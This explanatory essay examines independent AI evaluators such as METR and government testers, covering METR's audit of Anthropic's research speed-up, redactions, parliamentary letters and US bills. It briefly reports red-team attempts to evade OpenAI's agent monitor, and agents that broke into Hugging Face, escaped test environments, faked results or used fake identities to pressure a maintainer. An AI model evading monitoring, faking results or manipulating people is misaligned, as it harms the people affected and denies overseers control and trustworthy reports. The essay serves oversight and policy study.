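Any expert can judge the reasoning in a lab's safety report, but an evaluator with access can also run the model, test the lab's safeguards and compare the report with the data behind it. In 2026 METR published summaries of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also spent three weeks trying to get past the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.

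METR also checks what labs claim about themselves. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using non-public material and found the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic's summary also counted a missing answer as a "no".

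METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because its own tests had shown that the model could not do the research in question. A professor could have criticized the survey's design, but someone who saw only the summary would probably not have spotted the miscounted answer. An aide who relied only on Anthropic's report would have reached the right conclusion for poor reasons, and might have trusted the same kind of survey next time.

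### From access agreement to publication

For its next large project at Anthropic, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. If models help build their successors, a lab's capabilities could grow faster than lawmakers expect, and outsiders would see little of that growth until the next release.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by explaining that, under the agreed terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers when it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

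METR's study of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. By October, six METR employees had Anthropic equipment and desks in its offices (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). They saw test scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received permission to try those models themselves (Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026)). The study was therefore closer to an audit of Anthropic's records than to a test of a model.

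Anthropic could limit what lawmakers learned at almost every stage:

| Stage | What Anthropic controlled | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | Whether to let METR in, and on what terms | METR kept control of its methods and conclusions |
| Gathering evidence | Which requests to grant | Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety |
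| Company review | Which non-public facts to remove | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Publication | No say over the main conclusions | METR published them, with a table of evidence it could and could not discuss |
| Questions from lawmakers | Whether to hand over the missing evidence | Anthropic refused a House of Commons committee |

The dropped check would have interested lawmakers, since outsiders have no other good way to verify a lab's statements about how much it invests in safety. METR had reached no conclusion on the check, so its absence doesn't suggest a bad result. Readers know about it only because METR disclosed that Anthropic had dropped it.

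### What METR concluded

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Readers can see one part of the evidence, an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

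METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic without AI's help would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run. A lobbyist could honestly quote the figure of 12, but an aide who heard it alone would get a badly wrong idea of how fast the models were improving.

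AP (2026) summarized the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing AI "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. Most lawmakers probably saw a similar summary that left out the range and didn't mention that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks.

Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a fair reason, because a description of how to speed up AI research would help rivals do it, and a faster race could make everyone less safe. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction served. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

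Evaluations of AI labs can be published without heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that labs use internally. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A study of research speed, however, bears more directly on what labs compete over.

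### The August risk report

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that the speed-up from AI was less than a factor of two. The version it shared with METR was less definite and gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

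In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

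Anthropic gave the public a firmer answer than the one in its own private report, which matters more than the trivial difference between 1.97 and 2. The public sentence was defensible, and an aide could not have found fault with it just by reading it closely. Finding the problem took someone who had read both versions. But METR's review didn't come out until November, so anyone in Congress who relied on the August report that fall had only the more reassuring version for about three months.

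### A committee asks for the rest

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the unredacted text of the METR study. In her December 4 reply, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland broadly accepted METR's conclusions but declined to share the missing material, calling it highly commercially sensitive. She acknowledged that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and described the decision as "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

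Byrne wrote back the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing such material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. In a letter with the same title, Byrne (2026) gave the company until December 11 to do so.

His distinction is a good one, because Anthropic's stated worry is about other developers, not a few MPs reading a document in a locked room. The company might fear a leak, but it had already trusted METR's staff with the same evidence. Even if Byrne gets the document, his committee will need help interpreting it, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings.

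### Government testers

A government can employ its own evaluators, who don't need donations or a lab's money. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test frontier models. Neither has much more power over a lab than METR does.

| | METR | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power to demand a model | None | None | None |
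| How it gets access | Agreements with each lab | Labs' voluntary cooperation | Voluntary agreements with labs |
| Who pays | Donors, with free use of models from labs | British taxpayers | US taxpayers |
| Whom it reports to | The public | Ministers | The Commerce Department |

In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that this raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models. In a written answer in December, the government still told Parliament that the institute was testing the world's most capable models before release and had a strong relationship with Anthropic (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*). Both can be true, because a lab can withhold one model and submit others, but an MP who read only the minister's answer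 would not have learned about the refusal.

Public employees can find serious problems when a lab cooperates. Bot Mutiny reports that in one of the British institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

Government testers work for the executive branch, so their findings don't automatically reach legislators. Ruberry also reported growing concern about the secrecy of the Trump administration's framework for AI security. Members of Congress could find it as hard to learn what the Commerce Department knows about a model as what the lab knows. METR is freer to publish, apart from redactions, but it is not fully separate from the government testers. According to its home page, it is partnering with the British institute and belongs to a US government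 consortium on AI safety.

### Whether the findings reach legislators

On September 30, 2026, Chris Painter, president of the independent evaluator METR, testified to a Senate subcommittee about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face and about similar incidents elsewhere. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) said policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". By then, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

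Sam Altman had declined an invitation to the same hearing, according to its chairman, Sen. Josh Hawley (Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Senators could still question someone who had studied the incident, which gave them an advantage over a committee that depends on the company. But Hawley used the hearing to promote a forthcoming bill that would make companies liable for their agents' attacks (Roll Call (2026), in *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). He did not need METR to persuade him that there was a problem, so in Hall and Deardorff's terms, the testimony helped an ally do something he already wanted to do.

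Members also hear from researchers in private. In September, Sen. Bernie Sanders arranged an hour-long briefing for senators of both parties with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

Evaluators' work is harder to find in legislation. When the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released their outline in November, they cited recent incidents and experts' warnings but named no evaluator or test result (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs). They may have read METR's work, but the incidents alone would explain what they wrote.

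Byrne's letters are the clearest case of an evaluator's finding prompting a legislator to act. His committee was already interested in AI safety and in September had invited four labs and the British institute to give evidence.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee considered asking whether the law should require safety tests before release, according to its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). The METR study gave Byrne a specific document to pursue. The study raised the priority of a risk the committee already took seriously, but nobody has measured whether it changed any member's view.

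### Who pays, who grants access and who picks the tests

METR has its own funding, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that standard fairly well. The operational part is harder for any evaluator to meet, because testing unreleased models requires the lab's cooperation. METR notes that it could later lose access to companies if it criticizes redactions.

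METR's evaluators also have personal ties to the labs. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, has too few people, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, although a bank can't ask those supervisors to leave.

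METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to the labs. It published two unfavorable reviews of Anthropic's reasoning in 2026 and has reported weaknesses in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring. Its lack of authority is a more serious problem, which more candor would not fix. After the Hugging Face break-in, critics complained that OpenAI had limited the scope of the outside investigation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer did this after a crash, according to Fortune (2026). Two experts quoted by Common Dreams wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in groups such as METR to help.

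Labs have reason to be cautious about sharing secrets with evaluators, because an evaluator that holds several labs' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believed they got no sensitive information.

The choice of tests also affects which risks lawmakers hear about. METR studies what models can do on their own, whether AI is speeding up AI research, and whether labs can catch misbehaving agents. SecureBio, which also evaluates Anthropic's models, specializes in biological threats. Neither specializes in biased hiring software, police surveillance or job loss. Outsiders can study some other risks without a lab's help, as child-safety groups have done with chatbots. But only the company's own records would show, for example, how often distressed teenagers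 talk to its chatbot and what happens next. If evaluators with access never ask for such records, Congress will have much better evidence on catastrophic risks than on others, and may wrongly assume that untested risks are small.

### Evaluators in the federal bills

All the main federal proposals of 2026 would give evaluators a larger role, but they differ on whom the evaluators would work for.

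| Proposal | Evaluators | An objection |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Outside auditors | Nobody has settled what a good audit should check |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Outside assessors, whom the largest labs would pay | Assessors would want to keep the lab's business |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department, and whom labs may pay | A duty to report only imminent risks of three kinds |
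| MONITOR Act | The government, before it approves a release | A lab may use a dangerous model internally long before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Evaluators would answer to the administration of the day |

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's draft says a lab's payment to an evaluator must not be "contingent on the evaluations' results". This would prevent a bonus for a good result, but it would not stop a lab from hiring a friendlier evaluator the next year. Congress could prevent that by having the Commerce Department assign evaluators to labs and collect the fees.

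The draft's reporting duty is also narrow. An evaluator who found an imminent risk involving a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. An evaluator who found the danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could apparently wait until the end to report it. METR's November conclusions would not have triggered the duty, because faster research is not one of the three dangers and METR thought the immediate risk was low. Yet legislatures most need this kind of early warning, because laws take a long time to pass.

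Under the MONITOR Act, the government would make its decision before a model's release, but that is still late for some risks. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before a lab deploys them publicly. In the Anthropic study, METR measured progress by the date when most employees got access to a model, which it considered a better marker than the launch date. Evaluators working inside a company could follow a model from that date or earlier.

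The main attraction of the SAFE AI draft is that a law would place government evaluators inside labs, so they would not need an invitation and no lab could remove them for asking awkward questions. Rep. Celeste Maloy, one of the sponsors, described the aim as bringing in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work.

Labs could reasonably object that an administration might misuse such access. Anthropic spent much of 2026 in disputes with the Trump administration, and would not want officials in a hostile department reading its plans. The government would also struggle as much as Congress to match the labs' pay, and an evaluator who works beside a lab's engineers every day may come to share their outlook or want a job there. Hashim and colleagues, who compared the bills, reported that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

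Congress would benefit less if the evaluators reported only to the Commerce Department. A law could require them to send the relevant committees a confidential version of each assessment, much as Byrne has asked Anthropic to do. Members could then see the evidence without revealing it to the lab's competitors, and a skilled aide or GAO's science team could help them understand it.
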